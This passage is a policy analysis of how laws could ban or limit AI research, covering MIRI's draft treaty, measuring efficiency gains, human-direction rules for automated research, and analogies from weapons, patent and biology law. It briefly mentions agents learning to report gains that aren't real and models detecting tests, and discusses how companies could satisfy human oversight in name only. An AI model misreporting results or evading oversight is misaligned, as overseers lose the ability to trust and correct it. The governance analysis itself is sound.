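The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons takes the broad option, banning lasers designed to blind people "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites this wording as a precedent for banning a technology before it spreads. The broad option suits lasers because few weapons designers have an innocent reason to build in a blinding function. A similarly worded ban on research meant to make AI training cheaper would cover almost any change to an AI company's training code, because cheaper training is almost always one of the reasons for the change.

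The purpose of a project can also change during the work. Suppose a team starts studying in January why training runs crash. In March it finds that a setting that prevents crashes also lets the model learn as much with a fifth less computation. Under a ban defined by purpose, the research becomes unlawful in April, when managers tell the team to develop the setting for the next model. By then the team has already made the valuable discovery and may need only another week of engineering. If the managers instead switch the setting on without further work, nobody has done research for the forbidden purpose.

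Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper about machine translation. A ban on research meant to produce general-purpose AI would probably not have covered their work.

One partial remedy is to make researchers state their aims in advance. Scher suggests organizations doing work close to the forbidden kind register their research plans with the inspecting authority. A team whose aim changed would have to register again, and failing to do so is much easier to prove than the change of aim itself. Breaches would then come from the authority's mistakes in classifying a plan or from people evading registration. The authority would still have to judge from a plan what the research might lead to, and Scher concedes that predicting this is "inherently difficult".

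### The research clause in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's draft treaty describes the research by its subject and effects and mostly ignores the researchers' aims. The draft has two versions. The broader one, *Article VIII*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and designates five kinds of work as Restricted Research. The narrower one is in the November 2025 report by Scher and colleagues of MIRI's Technical Governance Team. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* uses the narrower wording.

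| Subject | Book version | November 2025 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods of building AI | Improvements to the methods used to create frontier models that would make models more capable, or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Improvements to training general-purpose AI that would "significantly increase" capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed |
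| Training spread over many places | All distributed or decentralized training methods, and methods optimized for consumer hardware | Such methods if they would allow superintelligence to be built outside monitored facilities, and methods specifically optimized to evade the compute limits |
| Other kinds of AI | All research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning | No separate category, but the article covers other paradigms where the research would materially advance toward superintelligence |
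| Making chips | Advances in fabricating AI-relevant chips or their components | The same |
| Designing chips | More powerful or more efficient AI chips | The same |

The categories address different problems. Distributed training doesn't necessarily make a model better, but it could let a developer train across many small sites that inspectors would miss. More efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data center easier to hide. The book version's category for other paradigms has no test of effect, so it would cover a lecturer's work on an old-fashioned logic program. That category is included because a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to rush to develop other paradigms.

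The category in the first row of the table matters most for automated AI research. In the book version, it relies on the term "methods used to create frontier models", which If Anyone Builds It defines in Article II. The term includes model architectures, optimizers (the rules for adjusting a model's weights after each batch), data curation, data generation, ways of splitting work across chips, and post-training. It excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. The term therefore covers filtering junk out of a dataset but not writing software that lets a hundred copies of a finished model work together, even if the group can do far more than one copy could. This looks like an unintended gap, because Scher and colleagues say in their commentary that the ban needs to cover advances in inference as well as training.

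The two versions also treat small improvements differently. The book version sets no minimum size, so the agent that rewrites a kernel overnight and cuts training costs by 5% has done Restricted Research. The November version would probably permit this, because 5% is not a dramatic reduction. It also permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, as long as the research doesn't advance general cognitive capabilities. The transformer shows how hard it is to apply that condition when the research is being done.

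In both versions, a Research Controls division classifies each Restricted activity as Controlled or Banned, and it can also revise the categories. Controlled Research is allowed, but governments must monitor it and open it to review. They must prevent Banned Research, and may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The list is long because a company in one country could hire someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. But Article VIII gives no test for deciding which activities are Banned, so an engineer who read the whole treaty still wouldn't know whether a new optimizer required a report or would lead to a prison sentence.

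MIRI's team has publicly acknowledged that it doesn't yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII. In June 2026, Scher analyzed how to verify a research ban while "remaining agnostic about what specific research would be prohibited". Dividing the work this way is reasonable, but the definition of the banned research affects how easily the ban can be verified. Scher points out that inspectors could check a ban on all new training by distinguishing training from inference, but that most realistic definitions would be much harder to check from chip activity.

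### One rule for people and machines

Article VIII requires governments to prevent Banned Research "by any entity", so a new training method counts as Banned Research whether a professor worked it out on paper or ten thousand AI agents found it by trial and error. The article bans AI progress, and it covers automated research because that is one way of making progress.

This makes the rule much easier to enforce. Code looks much the same whoever wrote it, but an inspector who finds a forbidden method doesn't need to work out how much of it came from an agent. A company can't avoid the ban by having an employee sign off on the agents' discoveries. The rule also wouldn't need rewriting as AI systems take over more of the research, which Scher expects to happen before any such agreement takes effect.

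The clause forbids far more than the people who want limits on automated research have generally asked for. A graduate student with a good idea about optimizers would need permission to pursue it and might not be allowed to teach it. Scher informally estimates that criminalization would cut the total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. MIRI wants that reduction, but someone who would accept AI progress at the speed of human researchers has a good reason to reject the clause. In the United States, the restrictions on teaching and publishing would also raise a free speech question that the courts have never settled. The government tried in 1979 to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether information can be secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

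Treating machines separately also makes practical sense because, as Scher notes, intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than intensive monitoring of people. For example, a government could log everything an agent does, which it could hardly do to a mathematician.

### Measuring a gain in efficiency

Words such as "significantly" and "dramatically" call for a number. The usual measure of training efficiency is a ratio that researchers call compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it by comparing two training methods. If the old method reaches some level of performance with C FLOP, and the new method reaches the same level with C/f FLOP, then the gain is f. Suppose a score on a benchmark used to take 10^24 FLOP and now takes 8 × 10^23. Then

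f = 10^24 / (8 × 10^23) = 1.25.

The new method is 1.25 times as efficient, so it uses 20% less computation. A statute would have to specify whether it means the gain in efficiency or the saving in computation, because a method that uses 25% less computation is 1.33 times as efficient.

Even a gain of this size can bring a training run under a legal cap. The November version of MIRI's draft prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP. A model that needed 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP under the old method would be illegal to train, but a 1.25-fold gain reduces that to 9.6 × 10^23, which is legal. The limit on unmonitored chip clusters has the same weakness. Scher and colleagues allow clusters of up to 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, to go unmonitored. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, fewer than two H100s would do the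 work of 16 after two years.

To find the ratio, researchers train a series of small models with each method instead of one enormous model with each. They record each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. They then fit a curve of loss against computation for each method and read off how much computation each one needs to reach the same loss.

The curves of loss against computation are nearly flat, so a small error in the loss becomes a large error in the estimated gain. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the part of the loss that further training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^−0.093. Using 1.25 times as much computation lowers it by only about 2%, because 1.25^−0.093 is about 0.98. An error of 1% in that part of the loss changes the estimated gain by about 11%, so a true gain of 1.25 could be estimated as anywhere from about 1.12 to 1.39.

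### How the same method gets different numbers

Some of the error is random, because two runs of identical code give slightly different losses if their random starting weights differ. Researchers deal with this by repeating runs, which is affordable for small models but extremely expensive at 10^24 FLOP.

The choice of baseline can matter far more. Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, tested a change to weight decay in Muon, a recent optimizer. Weight decay shrinks a model's weights slightly at every step. When Xin ran the old and new methods with the same settings, the new one appeared to save computation by a factor of 1.52. After Xin tuned the settings separately for each, the factor fell to 1.03. The remaining advantage was real, since the new method did better in all four pairs of repeated runs, but about 90% of the original gain had come from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline.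 The models were tiny, and Xin trained them on a single cheap chip.

A company trying to stay under a legal threshold would want to tune the old method as well as possible before comparing it with the new one, while a prosecutor would prefer the settings the company actually used before. Both choices are defensible, because the prosecutor's baseline measures how much the company's training improved, and the company's measures how much the new idea contributed.

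The measured gain also depends on the benchmark. Adding more programming data could halve the computation needed to reach a coding score without improving predictions of English prose. Some improvements don't show up in a ratio of FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Flash Attention, a faster way to carry out a central step in a transformer, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations. Its gain is therefore exactly 1, even though it makes models cheaper to train. A drafter could count chip-hours or dollars instead, but those change with the hardware and the price of electricity.

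Scale is the biggest problem for a legal test, because the gain can grow or shrink as models get larger. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned eleven optimizers, many of which had claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times. The best gave a speedup of about 1.4 times on models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times on models with 1.2 billion. A sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), reports that a newer optimizer keeps a speedup of 20% to 30% at 1.2 billion parameters, and that its advantage grows with longer training. Xin's small advantage also grew with model size. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, warns that a method that improves a 100-million-parameter model may not improve one with 7 billion.

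The largest known gains look modest in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, the design that came before them. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one, and the researchers extrapolate a gain of about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017. They add that some methods might even do worse in small tests and better in large ones. Published estimates of the transformer's benefit also disagree. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues for a 7.2-fold gain, while Gundlach and colleagues cite the same paper for a 60-fold gain over the earlier design. If a statute set its threshold at a 10-fold gain, the transformer could fall above or below it, depending on the test or estimate used.

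A statute that measures all gains against a fixed baseline, such as the methods in use when it passed, could punish a company for research the company never did. If a newer method's advantage over the baseline grows with scale, a company that uses it to train larger models each year will show a rising gain even if it invents nothing. Gundlach and colleagues describe such a case, in which one series of models improves by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs and not at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

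Legislators could narrow these disputes by prescribing the test. *Navigating LLM Valley* asks researchers to report which settings they tried, how many trials each method received, how they picked the winner and whether the baseline had the same tuning budget. A regulator could require all of that, along with a fixed set of benchmarks and at least three model sizes. The result would still be a range, so a sensible threshold would have to be well above the likely error. A threshold of 1.25 would be too low. A threshold of 3 might be workable, though it would exclude most individual improvements. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, most single changes gave an improvement of less than a factor of two.

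Even specialists can disagree about the overall rate of algorithmic progress. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues used a rate of 3× per year. A month later, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

### Acting after the discovery

Even a good test can only be applied to a finished method. A researcher who tries 200 ideas on small models doesn't know beforehand which three will work. If the statute forbids producing a gain above some threshold, those three experiments are offenses and the other 197 are lawful, though the researcher did the same thing each time. Criminal law normally deals with this kind of luck by punishing attempts as well, but an attempt requires intent, so the prosecutor would again have to prove a purpose.

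MIRI's phrase "would improve" lets an authority act on a prediction of what the research would do, without waiting for the result. The evidence on scale shows that such predictions are unreliable. A cautious authority would have to forbid many harmless projects to stop one advance like the transformer, and might still miss it if the early results were unimpressive.

A law can't undo the discovery of a method, but it can ban its use. Under the November version of MIRI's draft, training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors read the code before each run starts. No one has to estimate a method's gain, because an unlisted method is unlawful in these runs however well it works. This seems to be the most practical output-based rule in the draft, although it appears in the article on training, not the one on research.

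Scher develops the same idea and acknowledges its limits. About half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s or the equivalent to develop, half the number that MIRI's draft would let people own without monitoring. A secret group could therefore invent new methods undetected. It would be caught only if it used them in a monitored data center, which a government with a large secret data center would not need to do.

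Inspectors could also test finished models for improvements that nobody can explain. Scher treats an unexplained improvement only as a reason to investigate, partly because models can increasingly detect tests and researchers can't yet predict how a given change in training will affect a model's abilities.

Purpose and result tests seem to work best when a statute applies them to different acts. A purpose clause could cover starting or funding a program to improve frontier training, with plans and budgets as evidence. A result clause could cover using a new method in a large run, which the code would show. The accidental discovery in March would then be lawful, but the managers would need approval to use it in April.

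### The case against defining the ban by its outcome

Some campaigners define what they want to ban by the catastrophe they fear. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a September 2025 post, criticizes proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI) that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. A rule triggered by extinction would apply only when nobody was left to enforce it. A defender could reply that "could lead to" refers to a risk, which exists before the harm. But then a court would have to decide how likely extinction must be, and the definition sets no threshold.

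*What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (TsviBT, 2024) asks whether fuzzy definitions are really a problem, given that the legal system uses them all the time. In the post, the lawyer replies that society can tolerate a mistaken verdict about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. Companies would also exploit the vagueness, much as multinationals arrange their taxes to stay just inside the law. If an AI ban relied mainly on fines, as the European Union's AI Act does, companies could treat them as a cost of doing business.

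The lawyer wants strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent, for crossing precise thresholds well before any disaster. The lawyer's examples are European regulators, who can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has stolen anything, and American law, which penalizes the export of restricted software without a license whatever the exporter intended. The export example supports strict liability only for civil penalties, because a criminal conviction requires a willful violation. Legislators who want prison sentences will therefore find it harder to leave intent out.

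The post's main model is nuclear arms control, which uses precise figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. The plutonium and uranium figures guide international inspectors, and the missile figures guide export licensing. Of the post's arms control examples, only the rule against nuclear test explosions is an outright prohibition. The precedent therefore supports numerical thresholds for inspection more clearly than for defining crimes.

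A law triggered by an efficiency gain of 1.25 would still act early, because a gain of that size is not a catastrophe. In that sense it is the kind of precursor rule that the lawyer asks for. The objection has more force against large, sudden gains. If a single discovery could take a laboratory most of the way to superintelligence, a rule that applied only after the gain was measured might come too late. But the post's example thresholds, such as the ability to replicate autonomously or to deceive systematically, describe what a system can do. They would bring back the difficulties of a capability-based definition, including that inspectors can't measure deception the way they can weigh plutonium.

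### Leaving research out of the agreement

A drafter can avoid all these difficulties by not restricting research. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers an agreement between China and the members of NATO that would slow AI only by capping the computation used to train a model. The paper takes the cap from Scher and colleagues but leaves out their research restrictions, so the agreement doesn't need to define forbidden research. Finke accepts that AI will keep improving under the cap.

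The paper is mainly about how such an agreement should end. It recommends an initial term of five years, with a possible extension of two. During the initial term, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, a legal run at the end of the five years would match one 243 times (3^5) as large at the start. The true figure might be much lower, because Gundlach and colleagues find that most past progress came from methods that help only as computing budgets grow, and a cap would prevent that growth. It would be far higher if the estimate of a 60-fold fall each year is right.

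Finke wants the conditions for relaxing the cap to include progress against the dangers of AI. That progress depends partly on safety research, which a broad research ban might obstruct. But if research is unrestricted, companies that expect the cap to expire could spend the five years perfecting training methods that they are not yet allowed to use at full scale. Finke recognizes that developers might prepare in this way, and suggests that the agreement might need amending to cover it. The amendment would have to specify which preparations are forbidden.

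## Separating AI-assisted research from autonomous research

A drafter can also leave AI research lawful in general and forbid only research that no person directs. This rule would allow the professor's work on a new optimizer, and OpenAI's researchers could keep using the agents that already finish many of their shorter tasks. It would also respond to the worry that nobody would be in charge of recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, used the idea in the title of a bill, the Human Control Over AI Act.

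### Khanna's bill and the California proposals

Khanna shared a summary of his Human Control Over AI Act with CNBC in September 2026, and as of early December no public text appears to exist. According to *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that autonomously change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban on an activity would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity, so the bill resembles a licensing system that starts with no licenses issued. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models and set standards for human control. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report directly to the agency.

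The ban on changing shutdown controls is fairly easy to apply because a shutdown control is an identifiable piece of software, and a company can usually find out which account altered it. The phrase "recursively self-improve" is much harder to apply. The words "on their own" clearly apply to changes in objectives and controls, but it isn't clear whether they also apply to self-improvement. If they do, a company might avoid the ban by having a person approve the work. Otherwise, the ban could cover a model that helps to build its successor under close human direction, which is ordinary practice at the largest companies. The bill's title suggests that the words do apply to self-improvement.

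The reported criminal penalties apply to employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, and to people who knowingly deploy an unauthorized system. Stan mentions no penalty for running forbidden research without deploying the result. The final text might cover such research by counting use inside the company as deployment.

California is considering similar limits. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends letting the state cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which it describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input". For automated AI research more generally, it recommends only transparency. In December, the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* announced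 a bill on the pace of AI development. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and stronger human oversight.

Research "without human input", taken literally, is unlikely to happen, because somebody has to start the agents and pay for the chips. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act uses a different test, which the Office of Rep. George Whitesides describes as whether work is completed "without human review". A manager who starts a project and never looks at it again has given input before the work but hasn't reviewed it afterward.

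### The decisions that make up human direction

People who direct research make at least five decisions. They choose the question, such as whether a model could learn as much from less data. They design the experiment, choosing what to change and what to compare it with. They approve each run before it uses the chips. They judge whether a gain is real or comes from a badly tuned baseline. Finally, they decide whether to adopt the method for the next model.

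A clause can require a person to make any of these decisions, but some requirements are more useful than others. A requirement that a person approve runs is the easiest to impose, since software already allocates the chips and could refuse to start a job until someone consents. But approval reveals little about who directs the research, because an engineer can approve a hundred runs of an experiment she doesn't understand.

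A requirement that people set the research question seems more relevant, but a manager could meet it by typing "find ways to train the next model more cheaply" and leaving the agents to work on it for a year. The drafter could require a narrower question, such as whether a particular optimizer works at larger scale, but the agents would then produce a list of narrow questions for the manager to accept.

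People may contribute most to safety by judging results. Training that rewards agents for high scores can teach them to report gains that aren't real, which a person can catch by rerunning the comparison. But checking results gets harder as experiments get more complicated, and it takes far longer than clicking a button to approve them.

A company adopts new methods for its main model much less often than it runs experiments, so a law could require serious human work at adoption without slowing the experiments. A clause covering only adoption would suit a drafter worried about what goes into the next model, but it would do little for one worried about the discoveries themselves, because agents could do all the research before that decision and leave a stock of methods that someone else could steal or use later. The most promising clause would probably require people to set a narrow question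 and to judge and adopt the result, and would require human approval of individual runs only above a certain size.

### Scales of autonomy

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published a ten-level scale of automation in a report on remote-controlled undersea machines. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer acts, and at level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores people. The scale grades one decision at a time, so it is best suited to approving individual runs. A statute should copy the distinction between levels 5 and 6, because otherwise a company could count an engineer's silence overnight as consent.

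*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that can each be automated to a different level: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. This model comes closest to what a drafter needs, because agents might design experiments with little supervision while people still judge every result.

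Newer scales for AI mostly describe roles. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, goes from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. It measures who leads the work, without separating setting the question from designing the experiment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, instead grades the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver steps in when the agent gets stuck or needs consent for something consequential, while an observer can only watch and stop it. This scale measures when the agent has to involve a person, so it covers the approval of runs well but does not show who chose the question or adopted the method.

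METR's task lengths measure how much work an agent can finish between human interventions. They don't measure how much supervision the agent actually gets, since a company may supervise a capable agent closely or hardly at all.

Assigning a single level to a whole project would hide these differences, so a statute that borrowed one of the scales would do better to set a separate limit for each decision.

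### Four approvals in 400 actions

Suppose agents spend 20 hours looking for a cheaper way to train a model. They take 400 actions, such as editing code, starting small runs and reading the results. Of these actions, 36 involve a real choice, such as which line of work to drop. The agents also write four proposals for an engineer to approve, covering the question, the experimental plan, one large confirming run and the adoption of the method. The engineer spends two minutes on each and approves them all. The agents judge the results themselves.

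| Measure | Calculation | Human share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | 4 approvals out of 404 steps | 1% |
| Working time | 8 minutes out of 1,208 | 0.7% |
| All real choices | 4 out of 40 | 10% |
| The five main decisions, counting approval | 4 out of 5 | 80% |
| The five main decisions, counting only those a person originated | 0 out of 5 | 0% |

The company would report 80% human involvement and call the project AI-assisted, while a prosecutor would report 0% or 1% and call it autonomous. Most people who watched the project would probably agree with the prosecutor.

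The share of steps is the worst measure for a statute because it depends on how the software keeps its log. If the log recorded every ten agent actions as one, the human share would rise from 1% to 9% with no change in what anyone did. Working time is harder to manipulate, but a company could still move toward compliance by buying faster chips, since agents that did the same work in 10 hours would nearly double the human share. It could also add human hours by paying people to sit in front of the logs.

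The share of decisions made by humans is closer to what people mean by direction, but somebody has to decide which choices count. An inspector who counted 96 of the agents' actions as choices would reduce the human share from 10% to 4%. Even with a fixed list of five decisions, the human share is 80% if approving a proposal counts as making the decision and 0% if it doesn't.

The scales don't settle whether the project is AI-assisted or autonomous. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, it is at level 5 at four points and much higher between them. On the scale by Feng and colleagues, the engineer is an approver throughout. A drafter who wanted more than approval could drop percentages and require a person to do specified work, such as writing the question or repeating a comparison before adopting a method. If the law accepts approval instead, the value of that approval depends on whether people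 check what they approve.

### Whether people check what they approve

The engineer had two minutes to review each batch of about 100 actions, or 1.2 seconds per action. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna also spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that a computer system had marked for rejection, according to ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023). The system compared each diagnosis with a list of accepted treatments, and doctors signed off on the mismatches in batches. They rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, although many states require a doctor to review such decisions. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The engineer could learn more in two minutes than a Cigna doctor could in 1.2 seconds, because a good summary can describe 100 actions, but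 in the example the agents write that summary themselves.

People who check an AI system's output carefully can still accept its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the rates were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misjudged most of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, although they examined every image.

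Better agents could make the problem worse, because reviewers would see fewer errors. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a target object in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewing experiments is a different task, but an engineer who has approved 99 sound proposals may also check the next one less carefully.

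The effort required to reject an AI's suggestion also affects how well people review it. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues ran a randomized experiment with 2,784 people who checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably. Both effects could weaken review at AI companies, which tend to employ AI enthusiasts and where an engineer who rejects an agent's plan may have to write a new one.

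A requirement to approve every action could reduce supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used its coding agent. New users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for problems, which may be a better way to supervise. A statute that measured supervision by counting approvals would not include this monitoring.

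*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly can't perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Green proposes requiring agencies to show that the oversight works before they rely on it. An AI law could similarly have auditors insert faulty proposals among the agents' real ones and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test their staff this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags. The hard part would be making faults that resemble the ones agents produce.

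### Human control in weapons law

Governments discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva have worked on the same question for more than a decade. Their draft text calls for "context-appropriate human control and judgment". "Context-appropriate" lets the standard vary between a missile fired at a ship on the open sea and a drone over a city. It also helps governments agree, because each can decide what its own context requires, but the phrase would be very hard for a criminal court to apply.

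The measures in the Geneva draft are more useful than the phrase. They include limits on the types of targets a weapon may attack and on how long and where it may operate. A commander can set these limits beforehand without approving each shot. An equivalent approval for AI research would fix the question, the number of chips and runs, and the files that agents may change. In the 400-action project, the engineer's approval of the plan would then control what the agents did next, even if she never looked at an individual action. She would have to choose the limits carefully, and the software would have to enforce them.

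American weapons bills define human control in different ways. Representative Ted Lieu's amendment to the 2024 defense bill, described in Fox News' *Experts warn artificial intelligence could lead to 'extinction'*, defined human control over nuclear weapons as the final say in selecting and engaging targets, including when, where and how. This is much better than a general reference to control because it identifies the decisions. Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act would have the Pentagon designate accountable commanders, who would keep "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over the use of force, The Debrief reports. It would also require detailed records of how commanders made decisions and selected targets, according to Gizmodo. An AI statute could likewise make a named person answerable for each research project, which would give that person a reason to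 read the plan.

A third bill, on autonomous weapons, has an exemption for cases where human judgment may be too slow. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says the bill would forbid intentionally lethal strikes without "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop". Oversight alone would satisfy that wording, and it demands less than a decision about each strike. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) notes that missile defense systems would be exempt. An incoming missile may leave no time for a person to decide. AI companies would ask for similar exemptions, and some would be reasonable. For example, an agent that restarts a crashed training run overnight keeps thousands of chips from sitting idle and makes no research decision.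 But a company could also describe its whole research program as too fast for human approval, and that speed is what many supporters of a ban want to prevent.

The comparison with weapons is limited. A strike has an identifiable moment when someone or something decides to use force, but research involves many smaller decisions, none of which produces the next model on its own.

### Human contribution in patent law

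Courts applying American patent law have to decide whether a person came up with an invention, a question similar to the one drafters face. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents that named an AI system, DABUS, as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that an inventor must be a human being. The court did not decide how much a person must contribute when AI helps.

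In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office adopted a graded test for AI-assisted inventions, borrowed from the rules for joint inventors. Each named inventor had to make a significant contribution. It was not enough to present a problem to an AI system, recognize the value of its answer, or simply own or oversee the system. Someone who designed a prompt to draw out a particular solution might qualify, but the engineer with four approvals almost certainly would not.

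The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025. Under the new guidance, the test for joint inventors doesn't apply when one person works with AI, because an AI system isn't a person and can't be a joint inventor. The guidance treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and returns to the ordinary test of conception, which requires a person to have formed a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The engineer would probably fail this test too, since the agents worked out the method. But the new guidance gives much less help with cases in between, and the office normally presumes that an application names the right inventors.

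A drafter could borrow the conception test and forbid the adoption of any training method that no person conceived. A person's quick approval of an agent's idea would then not be enough. But this rule would be too strict for many small improvements. If an agent tries 200 settings and finds a better one, no person conceived of that setting in advance. The rule would also allow agents to run and judge every experiment once a person had come up with the idea.

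AI companies under a research ban would have the same reason as patent applicants to exaggerate the human contribution. A patent holder who exaggerates may later face a competitor in court who can demand documents and has money at stake in proving that the machine did the work. An AI company would have no such opponent unless the law created one, which is a good argument for the auditors in Khanna's bill.

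### Whether human direction slows research

The distinction may matter less than its supporters think. Salvaggio cites a METR estimate that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace, mostly through AI assistance, before it had fully automated its research. If AI assistance can double the pace, and perhaps later triple it, a ban on autonomous research could leave much of the danger in place.

The usual reply is that people can only work so fast. Suppose a project used to take one person 40 hours. Let h be the share of that work which a person must still do, and s the factor by which agents speed up the rest. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

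1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

If the person still has to spend eight hours choosing the question and judging the results, h is 0.2, meaning a fifth of the project's original time still requires a person. Agents that work 10 times as fast make the project about 3.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast agents can't make it more than 5 times as fast. Autonomous research wouldn't have this limit.

But the limit depends on the eight hours. If the law instead accepts four approvals of two minutes each, h falls to 1/300 and the limit rises to a factor of 300. One engineer could approve 60 such projects in an eight-hour day, so the company would run short of chips long before it ran short of human attention.

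Waiting for people to become available might slow research more than the work they do. If a 20-hour project needs four approvals and each waits three hours for a reviewer, the project takes about 32 hours. These delays add up when each project builds on the one before, as in recursive self-improvement. A company can reduce them by employing reviewers around the clock, and it can run other projects while it waits.

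Fist and colleagues read the July letter from AI company employees as claiming that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. If they are, a human-direction rule would soon require companies to keep people in jobs that agents could do, and competition would push companies to make those jobs as small as the law allowed. The rule would then need to set a minimum amount of human work for each adopted method or large run. Companies could still hire more reviewers, but people who can judge frontier research are scarce and expensive, so the pace of research would depend partly on how many a company could find.

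A drafter who mainly fears losing track of what agents are doing has good reason to accept such a rule, provided that the reviewers can catch planted faults. A drafter who mainly fears the speed of progress would need to set the minimum in days and also limit computing power, because a company with enough qualified reviewers could comply and still move very fast.

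## What biology's dual-use research rules show

Governments have tried for more than fifty years to forbid dangerous biology without forbidding medicine. This is hard because so much of biology is dual-use research, meaning its results can be used for both good and harm. An experiment that explains how a flu virus spreads, for example, could help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. The United States has changed its definition of dangerous dual-use research several times since 2012, so there is now a record of what different definitions covered and missed.

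### The purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention

In Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The treaty has no list of forbidden germs, so the ban covers every germ, including any that scientists discover or build later, unless a peaceful purpose justifies having it.

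A ban on holding biological material without adequate justification is easier to apply than a ban on research with a forbidden aim, because outsiders can compare the material with the stated reason for it. For example, a vaccine laboratory might need a few grams of anthrax, but it couldn't justify a ton.

The word "protective" in the Biological Weapons Convention is harder to interpret. In 2001 The New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials considered this lawful because they wanted to learn how to defend against the weapon, but some arms control experts disagreed. The treaty has no inspectors who could settle such a dispute. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons program for almost twenty years, partly in institutes that also did civilian work.

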